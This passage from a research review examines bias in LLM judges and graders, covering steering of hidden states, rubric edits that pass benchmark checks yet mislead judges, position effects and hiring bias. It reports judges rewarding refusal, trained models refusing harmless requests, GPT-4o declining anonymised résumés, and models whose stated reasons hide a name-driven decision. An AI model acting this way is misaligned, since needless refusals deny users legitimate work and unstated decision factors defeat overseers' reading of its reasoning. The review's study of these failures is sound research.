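Unlike scalar reward models, LLM judges can read a rubric, so their internal states matter more for this question. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven judges released in 2024 and 2025, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. They drew 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks and collected an answer to each question from a pool of six models. For each of seven types of bias, they then made matched favourable and unfavourable versions of every answer.

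Some edits changed only a label or note, for example to say that 19% of previous reviewers had rated the response as high quality, that the text was raw AI output no human had reviewed, or that the author was a known extremist. Other edits changed the length or tone, or added "citation needed" markers. The judges then rated each answer from 1 to 10.

Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's scores, by an average of 0.36 points in GPT-4.1 up to 0.94 in Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues had little effect overall. In Llama-3.1-8B, the note about poor reviews lowered the score most, by 1.56 points, while an emotional tone lowered it by only 0.07. Even a note reporting good reviews lowered the score by 0.46.

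These drops may not all be bias. A judge that can't verify an answer might reasonably lower its score on learning that most reviewers disliked it. To address this, Xu and colleagues had people compare the original and altered answers, and the raters found them equivalent in quality. But the raters saw both versions and could tell that the answer itself was the same, whereas the judge saw only one. The prompt template in the paper has a slot for the response but none for the question. If the judges really did not receive the question, they had unusually little to go on apart from the cues.

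To find what changed inside the model, the researchers recorded its hidden state, the list of several thousand numbers that each layer passes to the next, just before it produced a score. They did this in three open models. For pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points, they subtracted the state for the original answer from the state for the altered one:

$$\Delta h = h(\text{altered}) - h(\text{original}).$$

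In Llama-3.1-8B, these differences clustered along a few directions, rather than the many expected if the cue had scattered the states at random. At layer 25 of 32, five directions accounted for 83 to 89% of the variation for each bias type examined, and the main one alone accounted for 39 to 47%. The phrase "the bias direction" is therefore shorthand for the main direction in a small group. Different types of bias had different main directions, which became easier to tell apart in later layers.

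### Creating and cancelling the bias

A direction that goes along with biased scores might merely be a by-product of them. Xu and colleagues therefore changed the hidden state while the model ran, a technique called steering. With $v$ as the bias direction and $\alpha$ as the strength of the push, they replaced the state $h$ at one layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and let the remaining layers run normally. Adding $v$ to an unaltered answer's state should lower its score as the cue would have done. Subtracting it from an altered answer's state should bring the score back up.

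The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The middle columns show how far the distribution of scores moved, in points, when the researchers added the cue's own direction, a different cue's direction, or a random direction of the same size. The second-to-last column shows how much of the gap between biased and original scores they removed by steering, measured on examples not used to estimate the direction. The last column shows how much they removed by having a language model rewrite the answer in neutral terms.

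| Unfavourable cue | Own direction added | Another cue's direction | Random direction | Removed by steering | Removed by rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reviews | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 51% | 9% |
| Missing citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 54% | 11% |
| Unreviewed AI output | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 45% | 15% |

The random directions show that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. Another cue's direction had an intermediate effect, which suggests that the biases share part of their internal basis but are also partly distinct. Steering was only a partial repair, removing about half the distance. It also changed the order in which the judge ranked answers. In the best correction for poor reviews, the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.67.

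The comparison with rewriting provides little evidence about written standards, because a second model edited the answer to remove the cue while the judge's instructions stayed the same. Those instructions included no direction to disregard reviews or notes about the author.

The judge's internal state also helped to predict which altered answers it would mark down. Xu and colleagues fitted a simple linear predictor to the hidden state's position along the bias directions and tested it on three benchmarks they had not used for fitting. It reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen answer that was marked down above a randomly chosen one that was not, so 0.5 is chance.

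The gap between these figures probably overstates the advantage of looking inside the judge. The researchers trained the linear predictor on examples of this judge's failures, while the text-based predictor was GPT-4o-mini, prompted without training examples. A text classifier trained on the same failures would be a fairer comparison. The result on new benchmarks still shows that the direction is not specific to the questions used to find it.

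### What a stricter prompt changed

One part of the study tested a written instruction directly, using two versions of the judge's prompt. The first described a fair judge and asked for a rating of quality. The second described a very strict judge and added that "only truly exceptional answers deserve a score of 7 or higher". The researchers ran each version with and without a request to reason step by step before scoring. The results for GPT-4.1 were as follows.

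| Prompt | Average score, original answers | Shift from unfavourable cues | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, score only | 8.46 | −0.745 | −0.486 |
| Strict, score only | 5.27 | −0.360 | −0.346 |
| Fair, reasoning first | 8.71 | −0.855 | −0.582 |
| Strict, reasoning first | 5.72 | −0.350 | −0.382 |

The strict wording roughly halved the penalty in points, although it named no bias and listed no criteria. This was partly because the strict judge's scores were closer together. The figures without reasoning imply that the standard deviation fell from about 1.5 points to 1.0. If the penalty had shrunk only in proportion to the standard deviation, it would have been about 0.51 points instead of 0.36. So compression of the scale explains around three fifths of the reduction, and the rest is a drop in the cues' influence relative to the spread of scores. The penalty in points matters if a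 developer uses a fixed pass mark, but *d*, which fell by only 29%, is more relevant for ranking answers against one another.

Asking for reasoning did not help. It slightly increased the penalty under the fair prompt and made almost no difference under the strict one.

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the penalty persisted under all four prompts, which fits the view that bias lies in what the judge has learned. But the same table fits poorly with a strong version of that view, because a wording change unrelated to the cues altered their effect. The experiment is also a poor test of precise standards, because a prompt that demands severity gives the judge no more information about what earns a 6 than one that demands fairness. On the precise-standards view, bias should survive under prompts this vague.

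### Whether a prompt could suppress an internal bias

It is tempting to reason that if a bias has a direction inside the model, only a change inside the model can remove it. This does not follow. A judge processes its instructions and the answer together, so the hidden state before the score depends on both. Let $m_P$ be how far a cue moves that state along the bias direction under prompt $P$, and $k_P$ how strongly the later layers convert the movement into points. To a first approximation, the bias under that prompt is

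$$\Delta S_P \approx k_P \, m_P.$$

A good instruction might reduce $m_P$, for example if telling the model to ignore a note about reviewers makes it give the note less weight. Or the instruction might reduce $k_P$ instead, in which case the note would still affect the judge's internal state but not its score. Steering adds a movement by hand and shows that $k_P$ is above zero under the prompt in use, but it can't show what either quantity would be under a different prompt. All of a language model's behaviour has some internal basis, including its obedience to instructions.

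Xu and colleagues claim less than this inference requires. They say the direction is sufficient to control scores, but that they have not shown it to be the judge's only route to a biased score. An experimenter could test the stronger claim by running the same matched pairs under a vague prompt, a detailed rubric and an instruction to ignore the cue, and measuring both the scores and the movement along the bias direction under each. The strict-prompt comparison doesn't show which of these two quantities changed, because it comes from GPT-4.1, a closed model whose hidden states the researchers could not record.

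*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared a written reminder with steering in one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which chose between its own summaries of news articles and summaries by GPT-3.5. The researchers counted a verdict as unjustified self-preference when the judge preferred its own summary but at least two of three other models disagreed. A reminder in the prompt about self-preference corrected none of these verdicts, further training on labelled examples corrected 49%, and the best steering vectors corrected 97%.

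The reminder's other results are hard to interpret. According to the table, it overturned all the verdicts in which the judge had rightly preferred its own summary and 88% of those in which it had rightly preferred the other one, but none of the unjustified verdicts. A judge is unlikely to err so selectively. The figures would make more sense as the shares of correct verdicts that survived, which would mean the reminder had almost no effect. Even then, the test covered only one wording and one small model, and the reminder gave no criteria for a good summary.

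Steering also overturned many justified verdicts, in which the judge had rightly preferred its own summary. Two of the vectors that corrected 97% of the unjustified verdicts overturned 87% and 93% of the justified ones. They pushed the judge towards the other model's summary whether or not it was better. The most selective vector still overturned about half of the justified verdicts. Further training corrected fewer unjustified verdicts but overturned only 11% of the justified ones. A direction that controls a judge's verdicts may therefore encode much of its legitimate judgement as well as its bias.

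## The case that written standards bring biases of their own

An LLM judge's score depends on everything in its prompt, including the rubric. On the third view, the rubric's wording, layout and choice of criteria affect the score along with the response being graded, and some of these effects shift scores in a consistent direction. So a detailed rubric may remove one bias and add another.

The photosynthesis example took the rubric as given and asked how often the judge misapplied it. Suppose instead that a developer changes the rubric from $R$ to $R'$ and leaves the judge and the responses alone. The score of a response $y$ then changes by

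$$S(y \mid R') - S(y \mid R) = c + d(y),$$

where $c$ is the average change over all responses and $d(y)$ is how far the change for $y$ departs from that average. If $d(y)$ is zero for every response, the new rubric is merely harsher or more lenient and favours no response over another. It introduces a bias when $d(y)$ goes with an irrelevant feature such as brevity. A large effect of rubric wording is therefore not enough to show that any kind of response loses out.

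### Edits that pass the usual check

Developers usually check a rubric by counting how often the judge agrees with human choices on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, which the ICLR conference lists under the title *When Rubrics Backfire*, show that a rubric can pass this check and still mislead the judge elsewhere. With $A$ as the rate of agreement with human choices, what they call rubric-induced preference drift occurs when

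$$A_{\text{bench}}(R') \ge A_{\text{bench}}(R) - \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad A_{\text{target}}(R') < A_{\text{target}}(R) - \tau.$$

The edited rubric keeps its agreement on the benchmark to within a small tolerance $\epsilon$, but its agreement falls by more than a margin $\tau$ on the target data, where the developer means to use the rubric.

The main judge was Qwen3-14B, which chose the better of two responses. The researchers tested it on four pairings of benchmark and target data, two about helpfulness and two about harmlessness. They compared the original rubric with one rewritten without any feedback on performance, one tuned on the benchmark alone, and one found by deliberately searching for edits that would cause drift. The table shows the percentage agreement with human choices on the target data.

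| Pairing | Original | Rewritten without feedback | Tuned on benchmark | Deliberate search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Real | 61.9 | 57.2 | 60.4 | 52.4 |
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Creative | 59.1 | 56.2 | 58.2 | 54.5 |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF-RMB | 82.6 | 80.2 | 85.0 | 54.7 |
| Harmlessness, Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 69.8 | 67.7 | 65.1 | 62.7 |

The deliberate edits changed benchmark agreement by between −0.7 and +2.0 points, so they would have passed an ordinary check. The largest drop on target data, 27.9 points, left the judge little better than guessing, but the drop in the other three pairings was only 4.6 to 9.5 points. Producing the largest drop also required someone to search for it using a sample of the target data. The middle columns, where the effect ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 2.4, are a better guide to what happens by accident.

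Careful reading would probably not have caught the edits. In blind comparisons, two language models and human raters tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. The edits also affected judges they had not been adjusted for. In the worst pairing, agreement fell from 82.2% to 60.5% with Gemma-3-27B and from 73.1% to 54.3% with DeepSeek-V3. The effect appeared in three judges from different developers, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one of them.

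Two worked cases in the paper show the direction of the bias, which a fall in agreement alone does not. In one, the edited criteria led the judge to prefer a minimal answer to a technical question over a more complete one, and a model trained on such verdicts gave one-token answers. In the other, the judge treated declining to engage as the safest choice, and the trained model refused harmless requests. In these cases $d(y)$ was associated with brevity and refusal, though the researchers chose them as illustrations.

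To measure the effect on training, they also trained copies of Llama-3-8B on labels from the original and the edited rubrics, and had a separate judge compare the results. With training and testing on target data, the copy trained under the edited rubric won 40.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 41.7% on harmlessness, where 50% would mean no difference. With training and testing on benchmark data only, it won 43.1% and 33.7%, even though the labeling judge's agreement on the benchmark had held up. This can happen because two judges who are each right 70% of the time can be wrong about different pairs, and models trained on their labels will then learn different behavior.

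### The order of the levels and criteria

A rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5 is in effect a multiple-choice question, and language models often favour options in certain positions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models as judges on chat responses, stories and news summaries. Each judge graded every text under ten orderings of the five levels, with each level appearing twice in each position. A judge that uses only the descriptions should therefore pick each position 20% of the time.

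On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B leaned the other way, with 27.8% for the first and 16.8% for the last, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. To separate position from content, the researchers modelled the appeal of level $\ell$ at position $s$ for text $i$ as

$$u_{i\ell s} = \gamma_{i\ell} + \beta_\ell + \alpha_s,$$

where $\gamma$ is how well the description fits the text, $\beta$ is the judge's general liking for that score, and $\alpha$ is the pull of the position. In this model the relative chance of choosing between two options is $e$ raised to the difference in their appeal. The standard deviation of $\alpha$ was 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B, so an option in a position one standard deviation above average was about twice as likely to win as an equally fitting one in an average position. For GPT-OSS-120B the standard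 deviation was 0.15, which gives a ratio of about 1.2.

When a judge scores several criteria at once, their order also affects the scores. This effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's best and worst position averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the dataset, and reached 0.80 in one case.

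These are mostly shifts in average scores, closer to $c$ than to $d(y)$. Rankings provide more direct evidence that some responses gain at others' expense. When the researchers replaced the usual order of levels with an average over the ten orderings, the top-ranked of four candidates changed on 15 to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may just be broken ties. A judge that sees one fixed order gives whole-number scores, so several candidates can easily share first place, whereas averages seldom tie. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference for any position, changed its top choice on 21 to 38% of prompts. The ranking changes are therefore good evidence that layout affects outcomes, but weak evidence that it consistently favours any kind of response.

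Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that biases of this sort come from the prompt and do not depend on which model is judging. The results on position suggest otherwise, since the same list drew one judge towards the first option and another towards the last. The judge learned its preference for a position, and the rubric's layout lets that preference affect its judgment. Drift from edited criteria is more likely to come from the text, because it carried over from judge to judge.

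### Score labels and graded examples

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied both the order of the scale and its labels. They tested five judges on four benchmarks and measured how closely each judge's scores correlated with those from humans or GPT-4.1. GPT-4o's correlations mostly moved by less than 0.03, but Qwen3-8B's were less stable. On one chat benchmark, its rank correlation with GPT-4.1 fell from 0.66 to 0.55 when the levels ran from 5 down to 1, and to 0.51 when they were in random order.

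No layout was best for every judge. Roman numerals usually helped GPT-4o and usually hurt DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges. On both benchmarks with human scores, listing the top level first raised GPT-4o's correlation with those scores. So even a developer who uses the conventional layout by default, with Arabic numerals from 1 to 5, is making a choice that affects scores.

The largest effects came from showing the judges a reference answer with its grade. When that answer had scored between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give the response they were grading a similar score. A reference answer with full marks produced the most accurate grading and much less of this bias. Lin's finding that official answers make grading more reliable thus comes from the favourable case, in which the reference deserves full marks. An example meant to show what a 3 looks like may push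 other scores towards 3.

### Predicting a verdict without the response

If a judge applied each criterion to the response, the criterion alone should predict the verdict only to the extent that some criteria are harder to meet than others. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict verdicts from only the text of the criterion. The criteria came mainly from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that physicians wrote, and the judge was Qwen2.5-7B. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails, was 0.80 to 0.88 depending on which model had written the responses, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

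The difficulty of the criteria could explain much of this. If small models rarely mention a drug's interactions, a criterion that demands them will usually go unmet, and a classifier can learn that pattern even if the judge makes no mistakes. The researchers ran two further tests. In the first, another model wrote pairs of answers, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It reversed the verdicts in 17.8% and gave both answers the same verdict in the remaining 44%. Tossing a coin for each answer would have given 25%, 25% and 50%.

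The second test kept the answer the same and replaced the criterion with its opposite. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. This result is harder to interpret, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. An answer that doesn't mention timing fails both "advises seeing a doctor today" and "advises waiting a week". A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversed material in both tests, and some of it may not have been a true reversal, despite a manual check.

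The study shows that one small judge often fails to follow its rubric, and stronger judges may do much better. A predictable verdict is also not in itself a bias toward some responses over others. A judge that ignored the response would be useless as a grader, but it would pass every matched-pair test because it would score both responses in a pair the same.

### Who chooses the criteria

A rubric can introduce bias through its content as well as through how a judge reads it. Its writer decides which ways of answering count as good, and a judge that follows the rubric faithfully will score answers according to that decision.

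The weights a rubric gives its criteria can determine which essay scores higher. In an invented example, a model's essay earns 90 for structure and 60 for originality, while a pupil's earns 70 and 85. The model wins by 81 to 74.5 if structure carries 70% of the marks, but the pupil wins by 80.5 to 69 if originality does. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports a real case. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature marked six student essays and 24 by language models on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays had higher totals, but on some criteria the students had the highest or joint highest average. The paper attributes the models' lead to what this rubric rewards, not to better writing in every respect. The study illustrates the problem, but with six student essays and three markers, it can't show how common the problem is.

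Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 medical consultations from HealthBench for Japan. Many of the original grading criteria depend on another country's emergency number, blood-pressure guidelines or insurance rules. Some can't be adapted just by changing names. In one case about cough syrup, substituting a Japanese product but keeping the rest of the criterion would have penalised a true statement about that product's ingredients.

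The researchers graded 18 models using both a plain translation of the rubrics and the adapted version. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% from regrading alone. On adapted criteria that deduct points for errors, wrongful penalties fell by 7.1 percentage points. The modifications also included rewording and repairs to the original rubrics, so not all of this is cultural. Yet the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about nine in ten pairs of models kept the same order. The foreign assumptions seem to have affected most models alike. A developer would hardly notice them from the leaderboard alone, but a model trained on those verdicts would lose credit for advice that is correct in Japan.

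Language models now write many rubrics, and their tendencies affect which criteria they include. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 1,147 difficult comparisons in which model-written criteria emphasised surface features such as format and length and neglected unstated requirements such as safety. Replacing them with human-written criteria raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. Another study they cite found that rubrics from one model resemble each other but differ from those of other models. In a third, naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark for judges from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models writing rubrics without examples missed the clinically grounded criteria found in human-written ones.

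The clearest of these biases is a tendency to list format and length as criteria, which can turn an unstated preference into an official one. There is less evidence about bias involving social groups. None of these studies used rubrics by different authors to grade the same answer written in two dialects, or by first- and second-language writers.

### Whether developers can measure and average out these effects

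Defenders of rubrics can reply that these biases are visible. A developer can reorder a list, swap the labels, or give the criteria to another author and see what changes, but nobody can do the same with the unstated impression behind a holistic grade.

The reply is largely right about order effects. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that averaging over ten orderings improved agreement with human scores, mainly for judges with strong position preferences. Three orderings gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%, while ten gradings in one fixed order gave only 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, and giving it examples for the top and bottom of the scale cut the position effect by about a third. Li and colleagues advise against random order, but the two results are compatible, because a single scrambled list can confuse a judge even if averaging over several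 lists can cancel its position preference.

Averaging has a limit, however. Let the score under version $k$ of a rubric be

$$S_k(y) = q(y) + b(y) + d_k(y),$$

where $q$ is the response's merit, $b$ is the bias that all the versions share, and $d_k$ is the part peculiar to version $k$, which averages zero across versions. Averaging removes $d_k$ and leaves $b$ untouched. Shuffling the criteria of a rubric that assumes the wrong health system produces the same assumption in a different order.

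Ding and colleagues could only partly undo the drift in their experiments. A majority vote of three judges recovered 3.7 of the 9.5 points lost in one helpfulness pairing and between 0.1 and 2.2 points elsewhere, which suggests that the judges shared most of the shift. Checking the rubric against a second benchmark roughly halved the drift on helpfulness but did not reduce the 27.9-point loss in the worst pairing.

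The contrast with holistic grading is also weaker than the reply implies. Researchers can measure a holistic judge's biases with matched pairs, as the experiments on reviewer notes and missing citations did. Writing the criteria down can also reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that in one set of legal tasks, rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.908 for pairwise comparisons. Seeing two responses side by side may account for some of that difference, regardless of the judge's instructions.

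A firmer advantage of a rubric is that people can correct it line by line. In the Japanese project, specialists accepted a language model's proposed text for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch, and other physicians then reviewed the result. The physicians could find a faulty assumption in a particular line and change it, which nobody can do with a holistic impression. They could spot these faults because they knew Japanese medicine, while the rubric's original writers had no reason to see those lines as faulty.

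## Whether graders obey an instruction to ignore a trait

Telling a grader to ignore a known trait should be the easiest use of a written specification. The developer knows which trait causes the bias and can forbid its use in a sentence, without defining good work. If graders respond to the trait anyway, a specification that never mentions it is less likely to stop them, unless it narrows the question until the trait has little bearing on the answer, as Quinn's rubric seems to have done.

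A complete test needs matched pairs graded both with and without the instruction. Let $G_0$ be the score gap between the two versions in a pair without the instruction, and $G_1$ the gap with it. The grader disobeys to the extent that $G_1$ differs from zero, but the instruction's effect is $G_0 - G_1$. An experiment that measures only $G_1$ can show that bias persisted but not how much the instruction removed.

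### Penalties for writing style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammar errors, in informal language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides") and in non-native phrasing ("2x is becoming 8"). Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the originals and the 180 rewrites from 1 to 10. The prompt instructed the models to judge only content and included the line "Do NOT penalize for grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style" and a similar ban covering informal language and non-standard English.

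The essays lost marks anyway. The table shows the average penalty in points.

| Rewritten essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant, and some varied little from essay to essay. The reported averages and effect sizes imply that Llama took exactly two points off at least 16 of the 20 informal essays, and that Qwen took exactly one point off 18 of the 20 essays with non-native phrasing.

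In mathematics and programming, only one of twelve comparisons was statistically significant, a 0.40-point penalty from Qwen for non-native phrasing in mathematics. This fits Lin's finding that graders are steadier when they can check an answer against something definite. But both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, which left little room for a gap, and their scores barely correlated with the researchers' scores.

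Some of the penalty may be justified if the rewriting lost nuance, and Jadhav and colleagues report no independent check that the rewritten essays were as good as the originals. But a loss of nuance should lower some essays' scores more than others. A deduction of two points from nearly every essay looks more like a fixed penalty for informality.

The study is a small preprint that tested models from 2024 on synthetic essays. Its scale described a 6 or 7 as partially correct with missing elements but gave no criteria for argument or evidence, so a defender of precise standards could fairly object that the graders had hardly any standard to apply beyond the prohibition. Every run also included the prohibition, so the results don't show whether it reduced Llama's penalty for informal essays, which was 1.90 points.

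### Detailed rubrics and the writer's background

Giving the grader a fuller rubric does not reliably raise its scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open models on essay scoring, giving them either just the names of the traits or the full rubric text, which described each score level. The full text helped on school essays with a single overall score, where Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five, went from 0.39 points below the human score to 0.05 below on a six-point scale.

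The full text made all five models harsher on one collection of essays by learners of English, which human raters had marked separately for content, organisation and language. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.19 to 0.34 points below the human raters on a five-point scale. On another collection by English learners, two models became harsher and three slightly less harsh. The models were especially severe on grammar and conventions, where learners are likely to make mistakes. But Kucia and colleagues did not compare groups of writers, so this severity does not show that the models treated equally good essays unequally.

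Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, compared an automated grader's scores across first-language groups, using 12,100 essays from the TOEFL test of English, 1,100 from each of eleven first languages. The grader was Gemma-3-27B, which Gayed further trained on 480 human-scored essays and prompted with the full TOEFL rubric. It placed 78% of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the human raters. Within every band, however, it gave higher scores to writers whose first language was European than to those whose first language was East Asian.

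Those bands are wide, with the medium band running from 2.5 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, and the public data do not include the human raters' exact scores. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' medium essays were probably nearer the top of the medium band. If so, even a perfect grader would have scored them higher than the Japanese speakers' medium essays. The difference Gayed found may be partly bias and partly a real difference in quality, and the band labels are too coarse to separate the two.

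*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports no bias by gender or by the writer's language of use in the automated scoring of French certification tests, except for a small language effect among essays on which the human raters agreed only weakly with each other.

In *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a conference abstract from March 2026, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 adolescents on a 100-point scale. Compared with grading the text alone, adding the writer's demographic details raised scores by 2.22 points, and adding a five-criterion rubric lowered them by 3.04 points. Adding both raised scores by 0.50 points, which was not a significant difference.

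The abstract describes the two effects as offsetting each other. The same figures imply that adding the demographic details raised scores by about 3.5 points when the rubric was in the prompt, compared with 2.22 when it was not. The rubric made the grading stricter, but not less sensitive to information about the writer. That is some evidence against the idea that criteria keep personal details from influencing a grader. However, the researchers had to invent some of the details (religion and social class), and a general rise in scores is different from a gap between groups.

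### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

The 2023 experiments in which a sentence or two reduced bias used fairly simple prompts. Karvonen and Marks ran a similar test, then added material that a real employer might include. They took real IT résumés, changed only the name and pronouns, and asked several models whether to interview the candidate.

Each prompt contained one of four instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another, from Tamkin and colleagues, warned of legal consequences and prohibited discrimination either for or against disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions. The longest was three paragraphs on neutrality, which warned that a language model might consistently favour one demographic group even with good intentions.

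In the simple setting, the difference in interview rates between Black and white candidates averaged 2 percentage points or less for every model. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The next table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for Black candidates than for white candidates when the company was Meta.

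| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Gemma-3 12B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 14.4 |
| Warning of legal consequences | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| Check for hidden assumptions | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 14.9 |
| Long statement on neutrality | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| Average | 8.9 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 10.3 | 11.6 |

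Two other open models, Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-3 27B, had average gaps of 2 and 4 points. Women also had an advantage over men, though it was usually smaller. Karvonen and Marks report gaps of up to 12%, which is the largest average over the four instructions, but the gap reached about 15 points under one of them.

No wording worked best for every model. The warning of legal consequences did best with Mistral and nearly worst with Gemini. Each cell is based on only about 220 to 240 matched pairs, so differences of a few points between instructions may be due to chance. The result for the last instruction is the most informative, because the gap was still between 8 and 13 points even though the instruction described almost exactly the bias that the models then showed.

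Differences in acceptance rates may partly explain the contrast between the settings. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the Meta one, and when a model accepts nearly everyone, a candidate's name can affect few decisions. But acceptance rates can't fully explain the contrast. When warned of legal consequences, GPT-4o accepted about 69% of candidates in the simple setting, with a gap of half a point, and about 61% in the Meta setting, with a gap of 7.1 points.

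Meta's careers page contains a lot of language about diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted that language, and the gaps remained about the same size. They also found gaps in the same direction with text from General Motors and the software company Palantir.

The instructions may also have contributed by drawing attention to race. The experiment can't rule this out because every prompt included an instruction, though models can show a bias in the same direction without one. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, with no fairness instruction. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 points. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant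 gap. These gaps are much smaller than those in the Meta setting, but the two studies used different models, profiles and prompts, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of the instructions.

### Reasoning that never mentions the trait

In the Meta setting, asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer cut the average race gap to between 0 and 4 points. The gap rose back to between 5 and 8 points when Karvonen and Marks also told the models to accept only candidates in about the top 10%.

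Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, in conditions where the gap was statistically significant. They found no case in which a model cited race or gender. They also examined the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 63 résumés where its decision changed with the candidate's demographic details, and found no mention of those details.

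In one example, Claude evaluated the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It recommended interviewing Williams on the grounds that her skills from government and military work were transferable. It rejected Baker, citing the same background and an outdated résumé format. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own. Researchers use the term "unverbalized bias" for a factor that changes a decision but doesn't appear in the stated reasons. Finding one requires comparing decisions on matched pairs, because reading the explanations won't reveal it.

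### Removing the name

If a model won't ignore a detail when instructed to, the developer can delete the detail from the input. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared instruction with deletion in Japanese. They converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one twelve male and twelve female names in turn. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Unlike Karvonen and Marks, the researchers also ran the test without a fairness instruction, so they could measure both $G_0$ and $G_1$.

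Without the instruction, the models scored women 0.162 points higher than men with the same résumé. The instruction told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. It reduced the gap by an estimated 0.023 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction may have removed as much as two fifths of the bias, but probably not most of it. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording, and the gap was small even without the instruction.

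Replacing the name with a placeholder reduced the gap by 0.135 points, from 0.139 in that comparison to almost nothing. This was almost guaranteed, because the male and female prompts were now identical and any remaining difference had to be noise (the models gave different scores to 17% of these identical pairs). The practical findings are more informative. An automatic filter caught every name, and average scores hardly changed. But GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés with the placeholder, so the researchers had to leave it out of this part of the analysis.

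Real résumés contain other clues to race, such as the candidate's college. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés, stating membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). In the Meta setting, with the same four instructions, all four open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, by averages of 2 to 8 points. A college also suggests things other than race, such as prestige and region, though the researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. A developer could delete the college too, but would lose information that an employer might legitimately want. The problem is worse in essay grading, because dialect or non-native phrasing appears throughout the text the grader has to read.

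### Editing the trait inside the model

Karvonen and Marks therefore left the résumé unchanged and edited the model's internal representation of race and gender while it ran. Their method, affine concept editing, resembles the steering that Xu and colleagues used on biased judges. Steering shifts every internal state by the same amount, whereas affine concept editing shifts each one by the amount needed to reach a neutral point.

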